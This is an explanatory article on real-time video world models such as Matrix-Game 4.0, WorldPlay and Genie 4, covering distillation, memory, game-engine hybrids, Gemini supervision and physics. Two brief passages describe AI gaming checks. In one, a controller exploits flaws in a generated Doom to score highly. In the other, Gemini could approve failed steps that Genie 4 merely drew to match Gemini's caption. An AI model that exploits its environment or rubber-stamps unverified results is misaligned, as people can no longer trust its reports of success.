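Here $h$ stands for the earlier frames and the other inputs. At the lowest noise level the frames are almost finished, so the prediction is easy. Training makes the student's prediction at the next level agree with that one, and continues up the levels until the student can predict finished frames from pure noise. Zhang, Qian and colleagues use 48 noise levels, and after this stage their student needs four steps.

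A second method, distribution matching distillation, improves the picture and reduces the number of steps further. It uses two additional networks. One estimates how to change a noisy sample so that it looks more like real video, and the other how to make it look more like the student's current output. The student's output $\hat{x}$ then moves in the direction of the difference:

$$\Delta\hat{x} \;\propto\; s_{\text{real}}(\hat{x}_t) - s_{\text{student}}(\hat{x}_t)$$

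For example, if the brightness of a wall averages 5 in real video and 3 in the student's, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, the two estimates at brightness $x$ are $5 - x$ and $3 - x$, ignoring the added noise. The difference is 2 for every $x$, so training makes all the student's walls brighter until the averages match. After this stage, Matrix-Game 4.0 generates frames in one or two steps.

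Dreamer 4 reduces the number of steps to four without a separate teacher model. Its network takes the step length as an input and is trained so that one long step ends where two steps of half the length would.

### The time budget at 24 frames a second

Matrix-Game 4.0 generates four frames at a time. At 24 frames a second, it has four times 41.7 milliseconds, or 167 milliseconds, for each group. It reaches 83 frames a second with one denoising step and 57 with two, which works out at 48 and 70 milliseconds per group. Each step therefore costs about 22 milliseconds, and everything else, such as decoding the frames into pixels, about 26. The last two rows below extend that pattern:

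| Denoising steps | Time for four frames | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 ms | 83 |
| 2 | 70 ms | 57 |
| 6 (estimate) | 159 ms | 25 |
| 48 (estimate) | 1,090 ms | 3.7 |

Six steps would just fit in the time available, but one step for each of the 48 noise levels would take more than six times that long.

At 60 frames a second, the budget shrinks to 67 milliseconds, which is enough for one step but slightly too short for two. Zhang, Qian and colleagues measured the 112-millisecond delay with one step but made their example videos with two. The delay with two steps is probably longer. During development, the delay fell from 367 to 121 milliseconds when the model's speed rose from 58 to 66 frames a second, probably because the game was running at 60, so a slower model left frames waiting in a queue.

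Fewer steps account for only part of the speed. The team's starting version already used four steps and ran at 4.5 frames a second. Going from four steps to one roughly doubled the speed, and engineering changes, such as a smaller decoder and 8-bit arithmetic, made it about nine times faster again. In WorldPlay, which also uses four steps, the largest gain came from the decoder. Splitting its work across several chips and using lower-precision numbers raised the speed from 3.8 to 16 frames a second.

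Published speeds also depend heavily on hardware. WorldPlay needs eight data-centre GPUs to reach 24 frames a second at 720p, and *Matrix-Game 3.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses nine to reach 40. When Xu and colleagues ran the public versions on a single NVIDIA H20, WorldPlay generated 1.3 frames a second, at 480p, and Matrix-Game 3.0 generated 5.3.

### Training a model on its own output

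During play, small errors build up because a world model trained on real frames has to continue from its own flawed ones.

One solution is to put such flaws into the training data. Wang and colleagues record the differences between Matrix-Game 3.0's predictions and the true frames, $\delta = \hat{x} - x$, and add randomly chosen ones to the real past frames:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \gamma\delta$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the flaw. The training target is still the true next frame, so the model learns to produce a clean door frame after a smeared one. Hafner and colleagues add random noise in Dreamer 4 for a similar purpose, but Wang and colleagues use their model's own errors.

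Developers can also let the student generate a long sequence from its own frames during training, then correct the result using distribution matching, which compares the student's output with real video in general. Comparing it with a single recording wouldn't work, because once the student has generated a different street from the one in the training video, the next frame of that video is no longer the correct continuation.

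Matrix-Game 4.0's training sequences run for up to about 480 frames, or 20 seconds at 24 frames a second. The two scoring networks evaluate only the last part of each sequence, where errors have had the most time to build up. The example videos last 40 seconds, so the model stays stable for at least twice the length of its training sequences.

WorldPlay provides some numerical evidence that this approach works. Sun and colleagues had the model travel along a path and back, and compared the return frames with the outward ones. The last training stage, in which the student works from its own output, raised PSNR from 16.3 to 18.9. Squared error fell by 46%, even though this stage also made the model much faster. The stage also gave the teacher the same memory frames as the student, so the gain may not all come from training on the student's own output.

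*Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about drift. It reports that LingBot-World 2.0, from the company Robbyant, generates 720p video at 60 frames a second and ran a session of more than an hour with no visible loss of quality. Its training also uses consistency distillation, followed by distribution matching on long sequences of the student model's own output.

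Xu and colleagues, however, found that LingBot-World 2.0's visual score fell by 11.5% between runs of up to 15 seconds and runs of 30 to 60 seconds, compared with 21.2% for WorldPlay and 5.3% for Genie 3. Part of the fall comes from the scoring method, which tends to produce larger swings in measured quality for longer videos. But that affects all the models, so it doesn't explain why LingBot-World 2.0 lost more than Genie 3. Visual quality is also separate from memory, since a model can produce sharp images for an hour without retaining where the player started.

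### Cached attention and its cost

A transformer recalls earlier frames through attention. Each token that the model is generating has a query $q$, and each earlier token $j$ has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, all of them lists of $d$ numbers. The output is a weighted average of the values:

$$o = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The weight $w_j$ is large when the query and the key match, so a token at the edge of a door can draw on tokens that showed the same door earlier.

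If later frames can't influence earlier ones, the old keys and values never change, and the model can store them instead of recalculating them for every frame. This store is called a key-value cache, and it grows as the player plays. In Matrix-Game 4.0, one compressed frame stands for four frames of video and has 405 tokens. Each token has a key and a value of 3,072 numbers in each of 30 layers:

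$$405 \times 2 \times 3{,}072 \times 30 \approx 75 \text{ million}$$

At one byte per number, a minute of video at 24 frames a second would take up about 27 gigabytes. The system already uses about 18 of the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes. Computation would also increase, because the model would have to compare each new token with 18 times as many recent tokens as it does now. Matrix-Game 4.0 therefore keeps only the latest 20 compressed frames, which cover 3.3 seconds at 24 frames a second.

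With enough hardware, developers can let a model keep a longer history. Wang and colleagues say that this is how the first LingBot-World, introduced in *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026), improved its consistency. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists LingBot-World as using 454 gigabytes of memory across eight GPUs and producing 0.6 one-minute videos an hour, presumably for the full model and not the real-time version. Before distillation, Matrix-Game 3.5 used 77 gigabytes on one GPU and produced 10.9 videos an hour. LingBot-World also has more than five times as many parameters, so its longer history isn't the only reason for the difference.

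A cheaper option is to compress old frames. Bai and colleagues describe FramePack, a method that packs a long history into a space of fixed size. If, for example, each frame took up half as many tokens as the one after it, the total could never exceed twice the size of the latest frame, however long the history:

$$N + \frac{N}{2} + \frac{N}{4} + \dots < 2N$$

The oldest frames would soon lose almost all their detail. In the village square with the blue bucket, the model might retain the colour of the stone but lose the bucket.

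### Finding earlier views by camera position

The most useful old frames are usually those that show the place the player is looking at now. WorldPlay keeps its most recent frames for smooth motion and adds a few older ones, chosen by how much their view overlaps with the current one and how close the two camera positions are. To do this, it converts each key press into a camera movement and records where the camera was for every frame. If the player turns back to the well after three minutes, such a system can look up the frames that showed the bucket, provided it has kept them and tracked the camera accurately.

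Even the right retrieved frame has less influence if it is very old, because transformers label each token with its position in time. Sun and colleagues relabel the retrieved frames as if they were recent, which raised PSNR from 14.0 to 16.3 in the long return test.

The search can be slow. Matrix-Game 3.0 originally calculated the exact volume that two camera views share. The faster version, which runs on the GPU, scatters sample points through the current view and counts how many also fall within the old camera's view, so 70 out of 100 gives a score of 0.7. Without this version, the whole system drops from about 40 frames a second to 6.6.

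View overlap can also be misleading. Two cameras may point at the same room while a wall blocks one of them, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may then retrieve the wrong frames. Matrix-Game 3.5 addresses this by storing small image patches at estimated positions in 3D space. When several patches land on the same spot in the new view, the system keeps the one nearest the camera, and the video model fills any gaps. The system doesn't store moving objects, because a person who had crossed the street might otherwise reappear on both sides.

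This resembles the stored geometry of Gaussian splatting, but the patches only guide the video model, which can still draw something different.

| System | Published speed | Hardware | How it recalls a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPlay | 24 frames a second at 720p | 8 H800 GPUs | Whole frames, chosen by view overlap and camera distance |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | Up to 40 at 720p | 9 GPUs | Whole frames, chosen by view overlap |
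| Matrix-Game 3.5 | Up to 20 at 720p | 1 H100 GPU | Patches placed in 3D |
| Matrix-Game 4.0 | 83 with one step, 57 with two, at 480p | 1 RTX 5090 | Up to three whole frames, chosen by camera position, plus the game engine |

### Tests that leave a place and return

WorldPlay scored 18.9 in Sun and colleagues' return test on runs of at least 250 frames. Gen3C, which stores a 3D scene, scored 15.4, and Matrix-Game 2.0, which has no long-term memory, scored 9.6. These scores correspond to root-mean-square pixel errors of about 11% of the full brightness range for WorldPlay and 33% for Matrix-Game 2.0.

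The test covers only about ten seconds of video, and WorldPlay does less well over longer periods. Qian and colleagues used one-minute videos and compared frames that were far apart in time but had nearly the same camera position. On the easier camera paths, WorldPlay scored 12.8, while Matrix-Game 3.5 and the first LingBot-World both scored 14.6. The Matrix-Game 3.5 score comes from the model before distillation, so it doesn't measure the real-time version's memory. Sun and colleagues themselves put WorldPlay's limit at about 30 seconds.

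Pixel comparisons also lower a model's score for legitimate changes, such as a pedestrian who has walked on, and for returning to a slightly different spot. Xu and colleagues tried to avoid the second problem by having each model generate a trip out and back, building 3D point clouds from the two halves of the video, and measuring how well the shapes matched. The score, out of 100, falls if old structures disappear or new ones appear.

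In first-person view, Genie 3 scored 80.1 on runs of up to 15 seconds and 61.8 on runs of 30 to 60 seconds. WorldPlay scored 77.2 on the shorter runs and 38.1 on the longer ones. Across all run lengths, Genie 3 averaged 72.1, followed by WorldPlay at 62.0, Matrix-Game 3.0 at 55.8 and LingBot-World 2.0 at 52.8. The model with the hour-long session scored lower on memory of places than WorldPlay, whose videos last about 30 seconds.

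The first LingBot-World scored only 43.9 here, although it had tied for the best pixel score on Qian and colleagues' easier paths. The two groups used different scenes and measures and may have run different versions, so the ranking of the open models is uncertain. Neither group is entirely neutral, because Qian and colleagues built one of the models they tested and some of Xu's co-authors work at Alibaba, which makes another. The evidence that memory gets worse within a minute is stronger, because all the models whose long-run scores Xu and colleagues report show this decline.

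### Letting a game engine keep the state

None of these forms of memory would reliably keep a door locked. Matrix-Game 4.0 leaves such facts to a game engine. Each turn runs as follows:

1. The player presses a key, and the engine updates positions, health, ammunition and other variables, using rules written in code.
2. The engine draws a rough scene with a black sky, a grey chequered ground, boxes for buildings and figures made of blocks.
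3. A template turns the engine's list of visible objects and their current states into a text description.
4. The video model generates four detailed frames from the rough scene, the description, its recent frames and up to three earlier views.

The engine corrects the layout at every step, so a building can't slowly drift out of place. It also supplies the exact camera position for retrieving old views. Several players could share the same world. A separate AI coding agent can change the rules on request and has turned a driving game into a police chase.

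The engine makes up for a weakness in the open models. On Xu and colleagues' first-person mechanics test, which covers errors such as walking through walls, every open model scored below 8 out of 100. Genie 3 scored 61.5, which suggests that a game engine is not the only way to keep walls solid, though Google hasn't explained how Genie 3 does it.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues demonstrate picture quality with examples from three games, in which the detailed frames follow the engine's layout and keep a steady look for 40 seconds. They report no numerical score for image quality or for returning to a place. The next fastest of the four similar systems they list has a delay of about 517 milliseconds, but it produces larger pictures, and they estimated its delay from processing times instead of measuring it from a key press.

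The hybrid gives up much of what makes Genie useful. Genie 3 can start a new world from a sentence, while Matrix-Game 4.0 needs an existing, working game and a video model trained separately for each game. To train these models, the team recorded 1,712 hours of four Unreal Engine scenes in both rough and detailed form, so a detailed version of each scene had to exist before the model could learn to draw it.

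The video model still has to remember anything the engine doesn't specify. If the engine stores the bucket by the well as a plain box, the bucket will be in the right place when the player returns, but its color could have changed.

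## Genie 4: sound, text steering and supervision by Gemini

Genie 4 generates sound along with the picture, lets people change a running scene by typing instructions, and works with other Google models that plan what should happen next. Hadsell and colleagues describe each feature in a few sentences on the product page and show clips. All the clips come from live sessions in which people moved around with a keyboard and mouse and typed instructions as they went, though Google shortened the recordings.

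The product page doesn't give Genie 4's parameter count, resolution or frame rate. Genie 3 ran at 720p and up to 24 frames a second. Without these figures for Genie 4, it is hard to tell whether its pictures look more realistic because they have more pixels or because the model predicts them better.

### Sound and picture from one model

Genie 3's worlds were silent. Genie 4 generates ambient noise, music and speech to match the scene, according to a TechCrunch report that appears in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that the model adds suitable background noise without the user asking for it.

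Users can also describe the sound they want. One of Google's prompts, for a river with two axolotls (pink salamanders), describes bubbling, gentle currents and muffled underwater acoustics. Another, for a saxophonist on a platform in the middle of a lake, specifies wind and water sounds, with no music from instruments that aren't in the scene.

Hang Qi, a research engineer on the project, gave some idea of how this works. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, Qi said that one model predicts the sound and the picture together. Google hasn't published a formula, but the simplest version would extend the definition of a world model as follows:

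$$p(x_{t+1},\, s_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t},\, s_{1:t},\, a_{1:t},\, c_{1:t})$$

Here $s_t$ is the short stretch of sound that goes with frame $x_t$. As before, $a$ stands for the player's controls and $c$ for the text. The alternative is to let a video model generate the frame and a separate system add the sound afterwards:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t},\, a_{1:t},\, c_{1:t}) \;\times\; p(s_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t+1},\, s_{1:t})$$

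In the two-part version, the picture affects the sound, but not the other way round. Suppose a plate smashes off screen, behind the player. A system that generates sound from the picture is unlikely to produce a crash. If it did, the video model would have no record of the sound and would probably draw a clean floor when the player turned round. A joint model that receives its own past sound could draw the broken pieces. Google hasn't said whether Genie 4 receives its past sound.

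A joint model should also make it easier to keep sound and picture in sync. A typical digital recording has 48,000 samples a second, so at 24 frames a second each frame spans 2,000 samples. The sound of a collision has to start close to the frame in which the objects touch. *拉爆游戏引擎？*, a technical analysis from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, notes that a system that generates sound and picture at different rates has to pass the timing of events from one to the other.

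Characters in Genie 4 can talk to the player and to each other, and Gangwar reports that the dialogue adapts as the scene changes. Their speech has to fit what is happening as well as sound realistic. For example, a railway inspector who has just watched a passenger drop a suitcase should say something about it. Qi said that Gemini models provide some help when a response depends on understanding the situation.

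Google lists the accuracy of real-time audio among the areas that still need work. According to 凤凰网, product manager Diego Rivas also admitted that the team hadn't fully worked out how to make sound and written text accurate. Neither statement makes clear whether the usual fault is a wrong word, a badly timed noise or a sound that doesn't suit the object.

### Steering a scene with text

A Genie 4 session starts with a text description or an image. During the session, the user can type short instructions to change events, the camera angle or the sound. According to TechCrunch, Genie 4 differs from Genie 3 in allowing free-form edits, for example to the weather, the camera, people and objects.

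Some of the abilities on this list date from Genie 3, whose promptable world events could change the weather and add objects or characters. Many users never tried these events, because Google left them out of the Project Genie prototype that opened to subscribers in January 2026. The clearest additions in Genie 4 are text control of the camera and sound, and the ability to carry out a chain of events with Gemini's help.

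凤凰网 describes a user's test of live steering. The scene was a Victorian tea table with coffee, cakes and a mouse in a suit. The user typed instructions for a porcupine to walk by and for the mouse to grow wings and fly. The mouse grew wings, took off and landed on a coffee cup. The user could also steer the mouse with the keyboard and switch between first-person and third-person views.

The user asked for one porcupine, but the article describes a row of them walking past behind the cup. This mistake is harmless in a playful scene, but it would matter if someone were using Genie 4 to test how a robot behaves when a single person enters a room.

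In another early test, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, typed one sentence about a neo-Gothic brutalist city inhabited by robots and horses. *谷歌新一代世界模型 Genie 4 发布，可生成 120 秒时长内容* (杨, 2026) reports that the city was ready within a minute and that Mollick then added a dragon and a friendly otter while it was running.

Live edits are difficult because each one has to change some things and leave the rest alone. When the mouse grows wings, the cakes should stay where they are. The model also can't redraw frames the user has already seen, so the wings have to grow from the mouse as it last appeared. 雷峰网 describes two ways to handle this. The model could store information about objects implicitly in its compressed frames, which suits complicated moving scenes but puts no firm limit on what an edit affects. Or it could keep an explicit record of each object and its condition, which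 would have to match the picture as it changes. Google hasn't disclosed which approach Genie 4 uses, or how the text enters the network.

Google's own prompts suggest which mistakes users should expect. In the axolotl prompt, Google specifies exactly two animals, repeats the number later, and ends by telling the model not to mix species or add legs. In a prompt for an illustrated city street, it forbids any readable text. Such warnings may only be a habit, but people often add them after seeing these errors.

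### Gemini Omni and "hybrid world models"

Google says several Gemini models contribute to Genie 4. One is Gemini Omni, which generates and edits video. Hadsell and colleagues write that it "anchors simulations in real-world appearance and behavior". Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* describes a fast version that processes text, images, audio and video together. Users can ask for a change in ordinary language, and the model makes it while preserving the parts of the video they want to keep.

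Genie 4 needs those abilities for sound and live edits. "Anchors" could mean that Google started Genie 4 from Omni's trained network, used distillation to teach Genie 4 to reproduce Omni's output, or had the two models run side by side. The first two seem more likely, since running a second large video model during play would make real-time speed harder to reach. Gangwar also writes that Genie 4 builds on Omni.

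Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, told reporters to expect more "hybrid world models". In these models, Gemini writes code and text, and Genie uses them to simulate the scene "at different levels of abstraction", according to Kulkarni, as quoted by Slashdot. For example, Gemini might write that a plate is broken, and Genie would determine the shape of every fragment and how the light falls on it.

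Kulkarni was talking about the future, and it is unclear how much of this Genie 4 already does. Its published examples use text. Code would do more than text, because a program could store facts that a picture doesn't show. If Gemini wrote "locked = true" for a door, the program could keep the door locked for as long as it ran, or until someone found the key and Gemini updated the value. This would resemble Matrix-Game 4.0, in which a simple game engine stores the facts and a video model draws them, except that Gemini would write the engine.

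凤凰网 uses the same label for Genie 4 and reports that the researchers describe it as a collaboration between a language model and a diffusion model. This description is second-hand, but it suggests that Genie 4 generates its frames by diffusion. Google did not say whether Genie 3 does.

### How Gemini 3.8 Flash supervises a scene

A model that predicts one frame after another can make every moment look right and still fail to show the consequences of earlier events. 凤凰网 gives the example of a kitchen stove catching fire. Smoke should follow, then the sprinklers should come on, and the people in the room should react. A frame predictor might instead show the flames burning for a minute while the cook goes on chopping onions, because each new frame closely resembles the one before.

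Genie 4 handles such sequences with help from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Gangwar describes as a guiding agent that splits the goal into steps, watches the scene, and changes the plan if the user intervenes. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), adds that Gemini checks whether each step is complete.

One of Google's prompts asks for a UR5, a common industrial robot arm, to release liquid from a pipette into a lab plate and set off tiny electric sparks. Google hasn't published Gemini's plan for this scene, but the process would go roughly as follows:

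1. Gemini splits the prompt into steps. The arm moves over the plate, the pipette goes down, liquid enters one of the plate's small wells, sparks appear, and the arm rises.
2. Gemini sends Genie 4 the current step, presumably as a short caption. In Google's robot demonstration, a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, supplies its plan in this form.
3. Genie 4 generates the next frames and their sound from the caption, the recent frames and the user's controls.
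4. Gemini looks at the new frames. If the pipette is still above the plate, it keeps the same step. If the liquid has gone in, it moves on to the sparks.
5. The user types "the plate slides off the bench". Gemini drops the steps that no longer make sense and writes new ones, in which the plate falls and the liquid lands on the bench.
6. The process repeats until the scene reaches the end of the plan or the user stops.

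Gemini can change its plan because the plan depends on what Genie 4 has generated so far. A script written in advance would fail at step 5, because the next caption would describe sparks in a plate that was now on the floor.

### Where the supervision can go wrong

Gemini can only check what the frames show, and they sometimes don't show the important result. 雷峰网 gives the example of the pipette scene, where the sequence looks complete if the pipette reaches the well and the arm rises again, even if no liquid came out.

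Suppose Gemini is initially 90% confident that the transfer will work. The arm rises after every successful transfer, but also after 80% of the failed ones. By Bayes' rule, its confidence on seeing the arm rise should be

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.92$$

So the arm's movement is almost no evidence, and a close view of the well would be much better. If liquid is visible there after 95% of successes and 5% of failures, seeing it raises Gemini's confidence from 90% to over 99%. 雷峰网 suggests that such a system should be able to mark a step as awaiting confirmation and look again, as well as mark it as in progress, done or failed. Google hasn't said whether Gemini 3.8 Flash does this.

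More troubling, the two models could confirm each other's mistakes. If Gemini's caption describes liquid entering the well, Genie 4 generates frames that show this, because it has learned to match captions. Gemini then rates the step as successful based on those frames, and the pipette's position need not affect the result.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model without a caption shows the liquid going into the well 95% of the time when the pipette is over it and 5% of the time when the pipette is a centimetre to the side. With the caption, those figures might rise to 99% and 90%. Gemini would then approve nine out of ten attempts that should have failed. This would suit a film-maker who wants the scene to follow the script, but a robot that practised in such a world wouldn't learn to aim.

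雷峰网 proposes starting from the same frame several times, changing only the position of the pipette, and seeing whether the outcome changes as it should. In some tasks, an independent program could also check results, such as whether a move in a board game is legal. But if the program gets its information from the generated picture, mistakes in the picture can make the check wrong too. The article makes a good case that this problem is a risk, but doesn't measure how often it occurs in Genie 4.

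Timing causes a simpler problem, because Genie 4 has to keep generating frames while it waits for Gemini to respond. If Gemini took 1.5 seconds to detect a red light and send an instruction to brake, a model running at 24 frames a second would have generated 36 more frames, and a motorcycle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would have moved 21 metres. The instruction might arrive after the motorcycle had crossed the junction. A system could label each instruction with the moment it refers to and discard any that arrive too late, but Google hasn't disclosed how Genie 4 deals with delays.

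The supervision could also improve Genie's memory. A line of text recording that a door is locked takes up far less space than the frames in which someone tried the handle, and Gemini could keep it for the whole session. Hadsell and colleagues write that Gemini models help to maintain "coherence and continuity", which might refer to notes of this kind. But if the notes record that the door is shut and Genie 4 draws it open, the system has to determine whether somebody opened it, the note is out of date or the picture has drifted.

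### Two minutes, one minute or a few

Gangwar and TechCrunch both reported at the launch that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. But Google DeepMind (2025) said in the Genie 3 announcement that Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes, and The Decoder reported that interactions could last that long. Two minutes isn't double that, so the comparison must be with some other limit.

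There are three candidates, all about a minute long. The first is how far back Genie 3's visual memory reached. The second is the length of a consumer session, since TechSpot reports that each Genie 3 world in Project Genie lasted about 60 seconds before resetting. The third is how long Genie 3's worlds lasted before limited memory caused them to start losing consistency, which WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation* reports from a Google talk at the Game Developers Conference.

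| Model | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | A few minutes | How long a world stays largely consistent | Google DeepMind |
| Genie 3 | About 1 minute | How far back the model can recall what it showed | Google DeepMind |
| Genie 3 | About 1 minute | When worlds start to lose consistency | WN Hub |
| Genie 3 | About 60 seconds | Length of a session in Project Genie | TechSpot |
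| Genie 4 | Up to 2 minutes | How long a scene stays consistent | Gangwar; Slashdot |
| Genie 4 | 2 minutes | Length of one simulation | 杨 |
| Genie 4 | Around 1 minute | Continuous interaction supported | Hadsell and colleagues |

"Double" most likely refers to the session length. 凤凰网, citing The Verge, compares the two minutes with the trial version of Genie 3, and 杨 writes that single simulations went from about one minute to two. On this reading, Genie 4 doubles the session length subscribers had with Genie 3, but not the length Google had said the model itself could support.

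Google's own figure for Genie 4 is lower still. In listing the model's limitations, Hadsell and colleagues say it supports around a minute of continuous interaction. Google hasn't explained the difference. The model may be able to manage two minutes while Google offers shorter sessions to save computing power, or two minutes may be a best case. About a minute is the safer assumption for anyone planning to use Genie 4.

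None of these sources gives Genie 4's memory window. A scene could look consistent for two minutes even if the model's memory covered only the last minute, as was apparently the case with Genie 3. To test whether Genie 4's memory lasts longer than a minute, someone would have to view a distinctive object, such as the blue bucket by the well, keep it out of view for 90 seconds, and then go back to it. A one-minute session is too short for that test.

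### Faults in the launch footage

According to Hadsell and colleagues, the drift in visual details and object permanence gets worse as a simulation runs longer, after several complex edits, and when the user moves around the scene. The last two are a particular problem because changing a world by text and exploring it are Genie 4's main uses.

Viewers on the forum Hacker News found examples in Google's own footage. Popular AI collected three of them:

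- In a flight on a dragon's back, a second castle appears as the camera moves.
- A castle tower changes from square to round between about 0:29 and 0:40 in the video.
- A motorcyclist who starts without a helmet seems to acquire one.

The helmet is the easiest to judge, because Google published the prompt. It describes a couple on a motorcycle at dawn outside Hong Kong, with a male driver who wears no helmet and a female passenger who wears an open-face one. The change therefore contradicts both the earlier frames and the prompt. The model may have mixed up the two people, whose faces overlap in the picture. The dragon flight is less clear, because although its prompt mentions only one huge castle, a second could have been behind the camera all along.

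The tower changed within 11 seconds of video, far less than the two minutes for which Genie 4 is supposed to keep a scene consistent. Because Google shortened its recordings, more time may have passed in the actual session. These are informal observations by people looking for faults, and nobody counted how many objects stayed the same. Still, they show that drift is common enough to turn up in clips Google chose to publish.

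Consistency is harder to judge in a scene of a crowd than in one of a castle. One of Google's scenes shows a packed Japanese railway platform in the 1980s. If a man in a grey coat walked behind a pillar and a different man in a grey coat came out, the scene would still look natural and few viewers would notice. Popular AI points out that producing another plausible commuter is different from keeping track of the original one.

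Genie 3's problems with multiple characters, real places and legible text also remain.

### Plausible physics and accurate physics

Google advertises "advanced physics" in Genie 4. Its examples include colliding objects, flowing water and a long ribbon of pink satin rippling over a meadow. iFeng (凤凰网) also mentions maple seeds spinning as they fall. The list of limitations doesn't include physics itself, but it does include complex interactions between characters and their surroundings.

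In Google's *Ask a Techspert* interview about Genie, the sign that the model is doing a good job is that "it looks realistic". This is a sensible standard for entertainment, but it tests whether the physics is plausible to a viewer rather than whether it is accurate. People are poor judges of exact speeds and forces, so a clip can look realistic even when its physics is badly wrong.

Popular AI makes the point with a watermelon. If one bursts convincingly in one clip, it doesn't follow that mass and momentum would stay consistent over hundreds of variations. A collision between two balls shows how someone could check this. The balls push on each other equally hard, so the changes in their velocities reveal the ratio of their masses:

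$$\frac{m_A}{m_B} = -\frac{\Delta v_B}{\Delta v_A}$$

Suppose ball A rolls at 3 metres a second into a stationary ball B. In one run, A slows to 1 metre a second and B rolls off at 4. A's velocity has changed by −2 and B's by 4, so A must be twice as heavy as B. In another run from the same opening frame, A stops and B rolls off at 3, so the balls must weigh the same. Each clip is physically possible and would look fine by itself, but they can't both show the same pair of balls. A game engine avoids this by storing each ball's mass as a number. Genie 4 has to infer each ball's mass from how it looks, and may infer something different each time.

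Small physical errors persist partly because of how video models learn. In a 720p frame, a ball 40 pixels wide covers about 0.14% of the picture. If the model draws the ball in entirely the wrong place, at most about 0.27% of the pixels are wrong, counting both where the ball is and where it should be. A training score that treats all pixels alike would hardly change, even though the error would ruin a game of billiards. Google hasn't said how it scored Genie 4's predictions during training, and it may have used a method that gives moving objects more weight.

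Published measurements of Genie's physics are scarce. Genie 3 did far better than the open models on the mechanics test by Xu and colleagues, though it still fell well short of full marks. But a test for errors such as walking through walls doesn't show whether objects fall or collide at the right speed. Popular AI notes that Google's launch examples for Genie 4 come without a reproducible physics benchmark.

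An agent trained in a generated world with inaccurate physics can fail in the real environment. In an earlier experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a generated version of Doom with very little randomness. It scored 2,086 out of 2,100 there but only 193 in the real game, because it had learned to exploit differences between the generated monsters and fireballs and the real ones, even though the generated ones behaved plausibly. Genie 4 is a far more capable model, so these scores don't indicate how large the gap would be for an agent trained in it, but results from its worlds still need to be checked outside them.

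### Whether Genie understands the world

Google DeepMind often says that its world models understand the world. The Genie 3 announcement describes them as systems that use "their understanding of the world" to simulate parts of it. In the abstract of a talk at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, Philip Ball and Stephen Spencer, who both worked on Genie 4, credit Genie 3 with "a rich understanding of the world" and cite its water, lighting and ecosystems. The claim matters to the company because it sees world models as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that for an AI to be truly general, "it clearly needs to understand the physical world".

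The best argument on Google's side is that a model can't easily predict a wide range of scenes without learning how things look and behave. Nobody has filmed a mouse in a suit growing wings at a tea table, so Genie 4 can't have copied that scene from a recording. To generate it and respond sensibly when the user steers left, the model has to combine what it has learned about mice, wings, cups and shadows, so something in the network must correspond to these regularities. Popular AI criticises the demonstrations but agrees that a model can learn something useful about physical behaviour by predicting how scenes change.

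In TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*, Eric Hal Schwartz calls Genie 4 an extraordinary piece of technology but argues that convincing fake worlds don't show that an AI understands the real one. Schwartz also objects to Google bringing AGI into the announcement. TechTalks had made a related criticism of Genie 3, saying it illustrated the fundamental challenges facing purely generative models.

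The faults in the launch footage are weaker evidence for the sceptics than they might seem. A tower that changes from square to round shows that the model didn't retain a detail, but a person can also forget a tower's shape and still know that towers don't change shape. Popular AI similarly warns that the errors don't prove that Genie 4 lacks an internal representation of space. Google hasn't disclosed enough about the network for outsiders to tell whether it has one.

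Errors about cause and effect would matter more. If "understanding" means being able to predict what would happen if something were different, the pipette test measures it directly. A model that understands pipettes in this sense would leave the well empty when the tip was a centimetre to the side, even if the caption described a successful transfer. It would also have to predict the correct result for a heavier liquid, a cracked plate and other cases rare in its training videos.

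By that standard, the Genie models have probably learned a good deal about how scenes usually look and change, including some of what makes walls solid and water flow. The evidence doesn't yet show that they can reliably predict the result of a particular action, because Google has published clips of things going as expected but hasn't reported how often they do.

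## Public access: Project Genie and the Gemini API

Until January 2026, the public had seen Genie mostly in clips that Google chose. On 29 January, Google opened Project Genie, a web app that let paying customers play in worlds generated by Genie 3 and publish the results, including failures. Google added Genie 4 to the app on 18 November and opened the model to software developers the next day.

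### Sketching a world

At launch, Project Genie users had to be at least 18, live in the US and subscribe to Google AI Ultra, which cost $250 a month according to Engadget's *Google's Project Genie lets you create your own 3D interactive worlds*. Product manager Diego Rivas said in The Verge's *Google’s AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs* that Google wanted to learn about uses it hadn't thought of. Shlomi Fruchter added that the company didn't yet expect people to use the app every day.

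Users design a world before they enter it. Google's *Get started with Project Genie* sets out the steps:

1. The user describes an environment and a character in separate text fields, or clicks "Roll the dice" for a surprise. Uploaded photos also work.
2. The user chooses a first-person or third-person view and gets a preview picture.
3. The user can add, change or remove parts of the picture.
4. Genie 3 generates the world. The user moves with the W, A, S and D keys, jumps with the space bar and turns the camera with the arrow keys.

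The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers* reports that the sketching stage uses Gemini and Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator. The app also lets users remix existing worlds.

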